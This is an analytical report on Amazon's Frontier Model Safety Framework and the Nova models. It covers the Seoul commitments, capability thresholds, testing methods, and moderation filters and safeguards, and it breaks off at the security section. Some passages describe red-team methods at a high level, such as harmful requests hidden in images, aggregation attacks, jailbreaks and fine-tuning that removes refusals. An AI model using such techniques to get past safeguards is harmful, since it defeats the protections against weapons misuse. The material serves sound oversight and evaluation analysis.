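# Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and the Nova models

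## What Amazon promised at Seoul

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. In it, Amazon names three dangerous things an AI model might one day be able to do: help an amateur make a weapon of mass destruction, help a moderately skilled hacker find and exploit serious new flaws in software, and carry out AI research without people. Amazon promises not to release a model that can do any of them until it has suitable protections in place. No law required the framework, but Amazon had accepted voluntary commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, under which each company would publish one.

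### Developer, host and investor

Amazon builds its own AI models, first under the name Titan and since December 2024 under the name Nova. Its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also rents out models built by other companies. Amazon has invested in two of the leading developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amazon's submission to the British government, listed the models then available through Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for ready-made models: Amazon's Titan, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2, and models from AI21 Labs, Stability AI and Cohere.

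The framework covers only frontier models "developed by Amazon". It excludes Claude models that Amazon hosts in its data centres, even though Amazon has a stake in their maker, Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own safety policies for the models they build. The restriction is consistent with the Seoul commitments, in which each company is responsible for "their" models, but it leaves out much of the AI that Amazon's customers use.

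### Some terms

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its tasks well, and they then hold what it has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model and, with some skill, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

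The companies at Seoul defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The commitments concern only frontier models, so, read strictly, they exempt a company whose best model trails its rivals'. Amazon uses the term "frontier model" throughout its framework without defining it.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must act, regardless of how likely anyone is to misuse the model. Amazon defined its thresholds by capability, though the Seoul wording also allowed companies to use estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model.

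Developers test a model to learn whether it has reached a threshold. The cheapest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked questions or tasks that allows like-for-like comparison between models. A good score on a virology benchmark suggests that a model knows virology, but it is weaker evidence that a beginner using the model would make progress in a laboratory. Red teaming is closer to real misuse because experts act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model through rewording and trickery.

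Uplift is the most important quantity for misuse. It is the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what search engines, published research and existing tools already provide. Researchers measure it with a controlled trial in which two groups get the same task and ordinary resources, but only one group also gets the model. If, hypothetically, 30% of the group with the model succeeded and 20% of the group without it did, the uplift would be ten percentage points. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so for the worst dangers they have to use a harmless substitute task, and the strength of the evidence depends on how closely that task resembles the real one.

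### The promises of 2023

Amazon first made public promises of this sort in July 2023, when President Biden convened seven companies at the White House. Amazon accepted eight voluntary commitments:

- to test its models by red teaming, with its own staff and with outsiders;
- to share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
- to give users a way of telling AI-generated audio and images;
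- to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders;
- to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- to report publicly what its models can do, cannot do and should not be used for;
- to research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The White House commitments that Amazon joined in July 2023 covered only future models more powerful than any then released, so they did not apply to Amazon's existing Titan models. They also set no level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model.

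*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well Amazon and the 15 other companies that had signed by July 2024 kept the eight White House commitments. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked the companies' public documents against them. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The evidence stops on 31 December 2024, a few weeks before Amazon published its framework.

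Amazon satisfied 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7%, level with Meta. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and the average was 53.3%. By commitment, the scores that Wang and colleagues gave were these:

| Commitment | Amazon | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 33% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 33% | 23% |
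| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 50% | 34% |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 33% | 35% |

(For the security of weights Wang and colleagues also give an average of 17%. The gap seems to come from Palantir, which they count at zero in one place and at full marks in another.)

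A zero in this scheme means that the researchers found no adequate public document, so the score measures disclosure more than conduct. Amazon got no point for a programme against insider threats because the researchers found nothing specific to Nova. Yet Amazon had told the British government in 2023 that it monitored for insider threats and had former law-enforcement staff to investigate them. The red-teaming score also looks a little harsh. The researchers record "no relevant evidence" of external red teaming, but under another indicator they note that Amazon reported using external red teams on Nova without giving results. In the other direction, Amazon earned a point for marking AI-generated audio because Nova produced no audio. Two of its three points for information sharing are based on membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI, which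 it joined in May 2024. A different team could easily have scored Amazon a point or two higher or lower. The missing red-team results do stand out, since outsiders need them to judge whether a model was fit for release.

In the autumn of 2023, before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, the British government asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, set out in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first was "responsible capability scaling", meaning a plan for managing risk as models become more able. The plan was to include the conditions under which a company would consider it unsafe to continue deploying a model or, where appropriate, developing one.

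Amazon named no such conditions. It replied that it judged Titan's risk against a baseline, for example by asking whether the model made harm by a malicious person more likely or more severe than internet access alone would. This is a test of uplift, though Amazon did not use the word. It said that, based on current evaluations, Titan added no safety risk over that baseline. For later models, it said that science still lacked a shared way to define and measure a "capability", a better account of how capabilities relate to risk, and methods for provably enforcing limits on what an AI does. These difficulties are real, but they are also reasons for caution, and Amazon did not say what it would do if a model became dangerous before anyone had solved them.

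*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, scored six of the submissions against 42 practices that the government had recommended. Amazon scored 58%, ahead of only Meta, at 48%. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, and OpenAI 74%. The reviewers praised Amazon's account of the physical security of its data centres but found the rest of its submission short and lacking in detail. They marked it down for not offering governments more information and for not committing to outside audits. They also complained that Amazon did not mention model cards, the standard documents that describe a model and its limits. This criticism is less fair, since Amazon had described its near equivalent, the AI Service Card, and said that it was preparing one for Titan. Of the six companies, only Anthropic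 had published a policy on capability scaling.

### The commitments of May 2024

The companies agreed at Seoul to write such policies by a deadline. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day, with sixteen signatories. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said the company was proud to endorse the commitments.

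The full text is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to do eight things.

Under Item I, Amazon promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, how well the protections work and, as appropriate, results from outside evaluators.

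Under Item II, Amazon promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model is to them. The company should take advice from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

Under item III, Amazon promised to explain how it would find and apply mitigations that would keep risk within the thresholds. These include changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights.

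Item IV: set out what it will do if a model reaches or passes a threshold, up to and including abandoning the model.

Item V: keep investing in its ability to do all of this, and keep checking that its mitigations are adequate.

Item VI: adhere to the first five items, with an internal system of accountability and with assigned roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

Under Item VII, Amazon promised to be open with the public about how it carries out the first six items, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share with trusted actors, such as its home government, what it cannot publish.

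In item VIII, Amazon promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework.

To show how they had done this, the companies were to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They could change their approach later if they announced the change and gave reasons. They also reaffirmed the eight White House commitments in nearly the same words. The gaps that Wang and colleagues found in Amazon's record therefore also bear on its Seoul promises.

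This is much more definite than what came before. Outsiders can hold a company to a written threshold, and the signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. The wording is still loose. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight items, a company may answer item VIII by saying that outsiders have no part, and there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Several companies missed it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the number of signatories at twenty after later additions. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, including Amazon, which leaves at least eight signatories without one.

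### Not to develop, and not to deploy

Item IV contains the strongest promise. Companies are to "further develop and deploy" a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme case, where no mitigation can bring the danger down far enough, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Deploying a model means putting it into use, and developing it means building it, which includes training. A promise about development therefore applies before any customer has seen the model. It is harder to keep than a promise about deployment, because a developer often cannot know what a model will be able to do until it is at least partly trained. In practice the promise has to mean stopping partway through development, which is presumably why item I mentions assessment during training. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the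 international scientific report on AI safety, understood it that way on the day, and welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. However, each company decides for itself whether a halt is due.

Amazon's framework cites the Seoul commitments as the reason it was written, but it makes only the half of this promise that concerns deployment. Amazon says it will not deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. It also promises to test models during training and to protect the weights of any model that reaches a threshold, but it names no condition under which it would stop developing one. For most misuse this omission matters little, because a model that no customer can reach does little harm. It matters more where thieves might copy the weights, or where the danger is automated AI research, which a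 company can carry out with a model it never releases.

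## December 2024: the first Nova models and AWS's responsible-AI policies

Amazon launched Nova in December 2024, two months before it published the framework. It already had a system for what it calls responsible AI: design goals for its models, filters around them and rules for its customers. That system still handles most problems in ordinary use of a Nova model, and Amazon wrote the framework to add to it.

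### The five models

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, announced the Nova models at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. Customers needed a Bedrock account to use them, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon launches Nova AI model family for generating text, images and videos*. Three of the models write text. Nova Micro is the fastest of these and accepts only text. Nova Lite and Nova Pro also accept images, documents and video, and Pro is more capable but costs more than Lite. Nova Canvas makes and edits pictures, and Nova Reel makes six-second video clips.

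Amazon claims "frontier intelligence" for the family in its technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), but the report's comparison tables show Pro scoring below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven of eight text benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Pro scored 46.9% and Claude 58.0%, each give or take 4.6 points. Pro was closer to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 48.4%. Even Pro might not have counted as a frontier model on a strict reading of the Seoul definition.

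Customers send prompts to Nova through Bedrock, by hand in a web console or automatically from their own software. The weights stay on Amazon's servers, but customers can fine-tune Micro, Lite and Pro (train them further) on their own data.

### Safety goals and tests

Amazon organises its responsible AI work around eight dimensions. The aims below paraphrase Amazon's definitions, and the examples come from the same technical report.

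| Dimension | Aim | Example from Nova |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Consider the effects on different groups of people | Tests on BOLD, a public benchmark for bias |
| Explainability | Understand and evaluate what the system produces | Research into why the models behave as they do |
| Privacy and security | Obtain, use and protect data and models properly | Access controls on training data and weights |
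| Safety | Prevent harmful output and misuse | Filters on prompts and answers |
| Controllability | Be able to monitor and steer the system | A partnership with METR |
| Veracity and robustness | Get correct output even from odd or hostile input | Training against attempts to bypass the safeguards |
| Governance | Build good practice into the supply chain | Reviews by responsible-AI experts during design |
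| Transparency | Let people make informed choices about using the system | Invisible watermarks in images and video |

These are directions to work in, with no set level that a model must reach. Under the heading "Our commitment to Responsible Scaling", Amazon accepts that risks grow as models become more capable. It then lists the voluntary commitments and summits it has joined, but gives no rule for deciding when a model would be too dangerous to release. The March 2025 edition still omits the framework, which was a month old by then. Its web references have access dates in November 2024, so Amazon probably wrote most of the safety chapter before the launch.

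Amazon did test Nova for some of the dangers that it later put into the framework. Its own red team developed more than 300 techniques for tricking the models, such as hiding a harmful request inside an innocent-looking picture. ActiveFence, a content-moderation firm, wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. For weapons of mass destruction Amazon brought in specialists:

- Deloitte's biology team asked 30 questions whose answers could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. It graded the answers for accuracy and for usefulness to an attacker, then probed further wherever the first reply looked worrying.
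- The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, ran automated tests on 39 hazardous chemicals, including chemical warfare agents. It also looked for aggregation attacks, in which someone assembles a dangerous whole from requests that each look harmless.
- Nemesys Insights, which assesses national-security risks, had eight experts plan two crimes in six-hour exercises. In one, a violent group obtains and uses radioactive cobalt-60. In the other, smugglers acquire highly enriched uranium and move it across borders. The firm followed these with uplift studies.

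Amazon published almost none of the findings, as Wang and colleagues also noted. The closest it came was to report that accuracy on 1,810 prompts about the hazard labels of common chemicals was consistent whether the testers asked in one turn or several, but it did not give the accuracy. Readers can't tell how many of Deloitte's 30 questions Nova answered well, or how many good answers would have delayed the launch.

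AWS (2024) also issued AI Service Cards covering all five models at the launch. A Service Card describes a service's intended uses, its limitations, how AWS designed it and how to get good results from it. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), the card current in July 2025, warns that Canvas may draw noses and fingers wrongly or produce inappropriate content. It leaves customers to decide what image quality is good enough and to test for it. Much of the card is therefore closer to a product manual than to an argument that the model is safe to release.

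### From prompt to answer

The first protection is built into the model's weights during training. Amazon starts by training a model on large amounts of text and other data, which gives it knowledge but teaches it little about what to refuse. It then trains the model on examples of good replies in several languages. Next, it collects people's preferences between answers, trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjusts Nova towards answers that score well. Amazon uses one reward model specifically for its responsible-AI goals. Developers call these later steps alignment training. When red teamers find a weakness, Amazon adds similar cases to the next round. It also tests for false refusals, because this training can make a model refuse harmless requests.

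Retraining takes time, so Amazon also puts separate moderation models before and after Nova, which it can update faster when a new kind of attack appears. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) sets out what happens to each request to a Nova text model:

1. Nova receives the prompt from the console or from the customer's software.
2. A filter checks the prompt against Amazon's goals for safety, fairness and so on.
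3. If the customer has set this up, the system adds material to the prompt, such as passages from the customer's own documents.
4. Nova writes an answer.
5. A second filter checks the answer.
6. The system returns the answer to the customer.

Suppose a bank runs its help desk on Nova Lite. When a user asks about overdraft fees, the system fetches the bank's list of charges at step 3 and Nova answers from it. If a user asks for a computer virus, the filter at step 2 should catch the request. A well-disguised request may get past that filter. Nova's alignment training should then lead it to refuse at step 4, and if it doesn't, the final filter at step 5 may still block the answer.

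Amazon does not let customers configure or switch off the filters on Canvas. Since October 2025, customers with an approved business reason have been able to have moderation relaxed on Lite and Pro (AWS, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). AWS divides the settings into safety, sensitive content, fairness and security (*Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*). Safety covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances, and security covers malware.

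There are good reasons to want this. A film studio needs violent scripts, and a security firm needs to study malicious code. Some controls stay on for everyone, and AWS gives protecting children and privacy as examples. It does not say there whether help with chemical or biological weapons also stays blocked, which would be worth stating.

Bedrock Guardrails is separate from Nova's built-in filters, and customers set it up for their own applications. A bank, for example, could use it to block questions about investment advice, which Amazon does not object to. Guardrails can make an application stricter than the built-in filters alone would, but customers who don't turn it on get only the built-in filters.

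### Rules for customers, and who enforces them

AWS also controls use by contract. Its Acceptable Use Policy covers all its services and bans uses such as illegal activity and incitement to violence. Its Responsible AI Policy adds rules for AI, and forbids customers to let AI perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. Customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as medical diagnosis, hiring or access to housing, must assess the risks and provide suitable human oversight and testing. They must also tell AWS on request what they are using the service for.

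It is less clear how AWS enforces its policies, because Amazon stated in the Hiroshima report that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts or the models' answers. AWS relies on software that examines them automatically. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which dates from when Titan was Amazon's own line of models, describes programs called classifiers, which sort content by type of harm and attach a level of confidence. No employee sees the prompts or the answers. Two departments, Trust & Safety and Fraud, look for abuse across the AWS cloud. According to Amazon, they use automated monitoring, human monitoring and outside reports, and they can block offenders or remove them from the service.

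Businesses have good reason to want this privacy, since their prompts may contain medical records or trade secrets. But an investigator who can't read the prompts presumably has to rely on the classifiers' labels, complaints from outsiders and whatever the customer chooses to disclose. That may be enough to stop a crude scam, but it seems weaker against a patient customer who spreads a weapons project over many innocent-looking questions, which is the kind of attack the Gomes Group tested. Amazon does not say in the Hiroshima report whether its software can connect such questions, or how many customers it has blocked for misusing Nova.

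### Where the framework differs

These policies and the framework address different decisions. If a landlord uses Nova Pro to choose tenants, AWS's policy requires the landlord to assess the risk and keep suitable human oversight. If someone asks a shop's chatbot for obscenities, Amazon's filters should handle the request. But if Pro could coach an amateur through making a nerve agent, the problem would exist before any customer used the model, and Amazon would have to decide whether to release it at all. Amazon wrote the framework for that release decision and limited it to three severe capabilities.

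A customer who breaks AWS's rules can lose its account. The framework is Amazon's promise about its own conduct, and no customer or outside body has comparable power over Amazon if Amazon breaks it.

Amazon describes the framework as complementing the eight dimensions, and the two share many safeguards. Amazon lists alignment training and the filters on prompts and answers among the safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold, so the everyday filters also matter for severe dangers. A setting that relaxes moderation of weapons content for approved customers does little harm while Nova isn't capable enough to help build a weapon. Amazon would have to reconsider that setting for a more capable model.

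In the framework, Amazon also said it would incorporate the document into an "Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program", so that people across the company could see what the framework requires and whether teams are following it. Amazon has published little about this programme. In the Hiroshima report, Amazon describes a central Responsible AI Governance team, which coordinates policy reviews and updates and presumably runs the programme. Other responsible-AI teams write requirements for the staff who build AI products and assess their progress against those requirements and the eight dimensions.

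This is a familiar way to run compliance in a large company. The answer leaves out who leads the central team, how many people work there and whether they can stop a launch. It also omits the framework, which Amazon had promised more than eight months earlier to bring into the programme. Amazon may well have done so by then, but outsiders can't confirm it from this answer.

### The Hiroshima report as a test case

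In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes companies' answers to a common set of questions about how they manage risk. Amazon's answers appeared around the end of October 2025 and concentrate on Nova. Because Amazon did not choose the questions, its answers are a fair test of how much it will explain.

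| Subject of the question | What Amazon answered | Adds to the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying risks | Points to the framework's thresholds | No |
| Using outside experts | Lists the same five activities as the framework, in nearly the same words | Very little |
| Reducing risks over a model's life | Gives a general statement and points to the framework's safeguards | No |
| Protecting weights, reviewing security, detecting insider threats | Gives one general sentence and points to the framework | No |
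| Detecting vulnerabilities and misuse | Names the teams that track attackers and block abusers | Yes |
| Technical standards | Names the standards bodies in which Amazon takes part | Yes |
| Data quality and bias | Describes training and the six steps of a request | Yes |
| Privacy | States that Bedrock does not store or review prompts | Yes |
| Governance | Describes the central team and the requirements for builders | Yes |
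| Sharing information about incidents | Speaks of a "structured approach" and points to the framework | No |

Some of the additions were already public elsewhere. Amazon's answer about testing includes the sentence "In this service card, we provide an overview of our methodology", which was evidently left over from a Service Card. The description of how Nova handles a request also closely follows the wording of the Canvas card.

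Amazon can reasonably point to the framework when the answer is there, as it is for insider threats. Its answer on classifying risks is less satisfactory. Amazon says it uses the framework to define and classify Nova's risks, but the framework leaves out bias, privacy and most other everyday harms. A reader who took that answer literally would miss the eight dimensions, which Amazon mentions only later, in its answer on governance.

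The OECD asked Amazon whether it shares information about incidents with others and whether it reports them publicly. Amazon replied that it balances transparency against security, and referred readers to the framework's passage on information sharing. There, Amazon says it takes part in the Frontier Model Forum and similar bodies, where companies can share findings about their models. It does not say whether it would report incidents to the public.

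## February 2025: the framework's thresholds, tests and safeguards

The first five pages of Amazon's eight-page framework set out the policy in four parts: thresholds, tests, safeguards and governance. The last three pages are Appendix A, which describes how Amazon secures its computers and data. The policy covers only severe risks that are unique to frontier models as they grow in size and ability, and that need specialised tests and safeguards.

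Amazon says little about why it chose its three dangers. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association Amazon belongs to, lists four features of a risk that suits such a framework: the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it would happen too fast to stop or be hard to reverse. A biological attack has all four features. A chatbot that treats job applicants unfairly may harm many people, but a company can find the fault and correct it.

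### The three thresholds

A model crosses one of Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds only when it meets every condition in the definition. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons there are four:

- **Expert-level, interactive instruction.** The advice has to be as good as a specialist's, and the model has to give it in conversation. A model that recites a correct recipe but can't work out why the user's third attempt failed does not qualify.
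- **Material uplift.** The user has to gain materially over public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Amazon gives no figure for "material".
- **A non-expert.** Amazon writes "non-subject matter expert", which could mean a school-leaver or a trained chemist who has never worked on weapons. On either reading, a model that helps only specialists stays below the threshold, even if it helps them design a worse pathogen. METR quotes separate thresholds for expert users from OpenAI and Anthropic.
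- **Reliable production and deployment.** The person has to be able to make the weapon and use it, and to do so dependably. Coaching someone to a finished nerve agent is not enough if the model can't also help to spread it.

Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so help with one type is enough to cross it. A device that scatters radioactive material is much easier to build than a nuclear bomb, and a model could cross the threshold by helping with that device even if it were useless for building a bomb.

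A model meets the cyber threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, enough material uplift to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and also automate their exploitation. Vulnerabilities are software flaws that an attacker can use. A model that finds unknown flaws but leaves the user to write the attack code does not meet the threshold. Neither does one that automates attacks through known flaws, although an amateur could do a lot of damage with it because many organisations are slow to install fixes. In Amazon's defence, hackers already have public tools for known flaws, so such a model might add little.

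Amazon's own staff have not always kept to this wording. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold as enabling "a non-expert" to discover and exploit high-value vulnerabilities. This description omits automation and the requirement that the vulnerabilities be new, though the paper later returns to "moderately skilled actors" and "novel" vulnerabilities. The difference is probably due to loose paraphrasing. It still matters because a model that helps hacking students but not complete beginners would meet the "moderately skilled" condition and perhaps fail the "non-expert" one.

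To meet the threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D), a model must be able to take the place of human researchers and handle every stage of work on new frontier models, from the first experiments to release. Amazon adds that these new models "will pose severe risk", for instance by speeding up work on enhanced CBRN weapons or hacking methods. This threshold has no uplift condition because the model must do this work without people.

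This is a very high bar. A model that did nine-tenths of the work on Amazon's next model almost instantly, leaving the rest to people, would cut the project to about a tenth of the time. It would still fall short of the threshold because it had not replaced the researchers. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for full automation.

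The condition about severe risk is hard to test because it depends on what a model that does not yet exist would do. It is also ambiguous. Amazon may mean that any frontier model built without people would be dangerous, or it may count only automated research that leads to weapons or hacking. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) lean towards the narrower reading in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework*, where they ask about machine-learning research "relevant to CBRN or cyber offensive applications". Under that reading, a system that could build ordinary frontier models entirely by itself might stay below the threshold.

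### How Amazon tests for them

Amazon says it tests frontier models during training and before deployment, and promises to retest a released model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities. Its maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in a dangerous field, and its safeguards evaluation tests whether the protections are adequate. Amazon takes both terms from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which defines them more fully.

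According to the Forum, developers usually run the maximal evaluation after training a model to follow instructions and before adding guardrails. Testers can use further training, carefully written prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and operate other programs). They should have a specific attacker in mind, such as someone who steals the weights but lacks the computing power to retrain the model much.

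The timing of the tests matters because testers who question a model already trained to refuse may record a low score for a capability that an attacker later elicits with a better technique. Amazon says it looks for the "outer bounds" of a model's critical capabilities, but does not say in the framework that it switches off the guardrails to do so.

Testers run the safeguards evaluation after the developer has added protections, mainly by prompting the model. The Forum recommends repeating the evaluation when the developer changes the training data or the protections, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. In some evaluations, testers look for tricks that defeat every protection at once. In others, they focus on one field, for example by checking whether a model still helps with new pathogens.

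Amazon names benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies as its methods. The benchmarks include public ones and private sets that it builds with experts. Amazon accepts that one test will seldom be enough and says that the tests should track the thresholds as closely as possible. The methods fit the conditions roughly like this:

| Condition | Most direct test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
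| Expert-level knowledge | Benchmark | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Interactive instruction | Red teaming by specialists | Whether a beginner would know what to ask |
| Material uplift for a non-expert | Uplift study | Whether the substitute task is as hard as the real one |
| New, high-value vulnerabilities | Red teaming on real software | Whether a less skilled attacker would get as far |
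| Full replacement of researchers | Benchmark of research tasks done without help | Whether success on short tasks carries over to a whole project |

An uplift study does not suit the AI R&D threshold, because it measures how much a model helps people, while the threshold concerns what a model can do without them. Amazon allows itself to add methods, but it does not specify which tests it must run on every model, how many people an uplift study needs, or what happens when two tests give conflicting results.

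It takes less work to compare a new model with one that a developer has already tested thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment. If a small model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a larger one that testers found safe, it probably poses less biological risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to a new flagship model that scores higher than all earlier models.

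### From test result to release

Put in order, Amazon's procedure is:

1. Amazon runs a maximal capability evaluation.
2. It compares the results with the thresholds. If the model is below all three, no threshold stands in the way of release.
3. If the model meets or exceeds a threshold, the testers report this to senior leadership, and the development team applies safety and security measures.
4. Amazon runs a safeguards evaluation on the protected model.
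5. If the safeguards adequately reduce the risk, Amazon may release the model. If they don't, it keeps the model back, adds more safeguards and returns to step 4.

The framework is inconsistent about whether a model below every threshold needs extra safeguards. In the part on safeguards, Amazon says it will apply them when a model crosses a threshold. But in the part on governance, it says that all its frontier models will undergo both evaluations before deployment and that it may not release them publicly "unless safeguards are applied". Taken literally, this means that even a model below every threshold must go through step 4.

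A hypothetical case shows how much judgement applying the steps takes. Suppose Amazon trains a model that is unusually good at chemistry. It beats its predecessor on every benchmark, and specialists who question a version that doesn't refuse requests rate its advice as highly as a professional's. Amazon then asks 100 people with no training in chemistry to carry out a harmless synthesis about as hard as making a chemical weapon. Of the 50 who have only web search, 4 succeed (8%), compared with 11 of the 50 who also have the model (22%).

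The uplift is 14 percentage points, which most assessors would probably call material, since nearly three times as many people succeeded with the model. But 39 of the 50 people with the model failed, so it is hard to say that they could "reliably" make the weapon. On this reading, the model falls just short of the threshold, and Amazon may release it with its usual filters.

A determined attacker would try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%. With web search alone, at 8% per attempt, it would be 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their mistakes or keep repeating them. Amazon doesn't say which meaning of "reliably" it intends, so an assessor who took it to mean eventual success could place the same model over the threshold.

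The baseline is just as important. Suppose a rival has already released a model with which 20% of beginners succeed. Amazon's model might add 14 points over web search but only 2 over the rival's model. Amazon measures uplift against "existing tools" and gives internet search as an example, which leaves open whether rival AI models count. A good argument for counting them is that withholding a model protects few people if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But counting them can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum's report on risk taxonomy calls "risk creep". If five companies in turn each add 4 points, no single release looks material, yet together they add 20. When Anthropic first assesses a model's risk, it limits this problem by using a fixed baseline from 2023.

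Two Nova models have already come close to the framework's CBRN threshold. Nemesys Insights found that Nova Premier had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. It also placed Nova 2 Lite below the threshold, but found that the model gave meaningful help with the technical side of planning a radiological attack. Krishna and colleagues report in their evaluation of Nova 2 Lite that Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring on relevant topics. That was sensible, but the framework does not require any extra safeguard for a model just below the threshold.

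Suppose that a later version of the invented model helps 38 of 50 beginners (76%) complete the synthesis, and that red teamers find it equally helpful with delivery. The model has now crossed the threshold, which, as Krishna and colleagues write about Nova Premier, "mandates additional safeguards or a pause in deployment". Amazon trains the model to refuse, adds filters, and asks experts to make 500 attempts to get the dangerous instruction out of it. Ten of the attempts (2%) succeed.

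Amazon's one example of adequate mitigation is that malicious people can no longer reliably elicit the capability. Amazon could reasonably say it has met this standard if the ten successes came from ten different tricks, none of which works a second time. But if they all came from one trick that works every time, the 2% average is misleading, because the trick will soon be on the internet. Amazon would then have to block the trick and test again before release.

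### Safety measures

Amazon divides its safeguards into safety measures, which stop users from drawing out a dangerous capability, and security measures, which stop people from stealing or tampering with the model. Its five examples of safety measures include alignment training and filters on prompts and answers, both of which Nova already uses for everyday harms. Under the framework, a filter may rewrite a dangerous prompt or answer into a safe one instead of blocking it.

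Before and during training, Amazon also reviews data and removes material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. A model that wasn't trained on a protocol for growing a pathogen can't simply repeat it, though a capable model may infer parts of it from ordinary biology. To apply this safeguard to a finished model that has just crossed a threshold, Amazon would have to repeat at least some of the training.

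Resistance to fine-tuning matters because a malicious customer could train a Nova model on examples in which it answers every harmful request. Amazon says it trains its models to resist this, but doesn't say how, or how much of this training they can withstand. Testers who use only prompts in a safeguards evaluation would not be able to measure that limit.

The fifth example is incident response. When someone reports a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's refusals), Amazon's staff pass the report on and fix the weakness. This can stop the jailbreak from spreading, but Amazon can't take back instructions an attacker has already copied.

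Amazon describes all five mitigations as "current", so they were already in use before any model had crossed a threshold. The list therefore doesn't show what Amazon would add after a crossing. The measures also address some dangers better than others. Filters can block an outsider's request for weapons instructions, but the most likely user of automated AI research is Amazon itself, and none of the five limits what work its own researchers may delegate to a model.

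### Security measures and Appendix A

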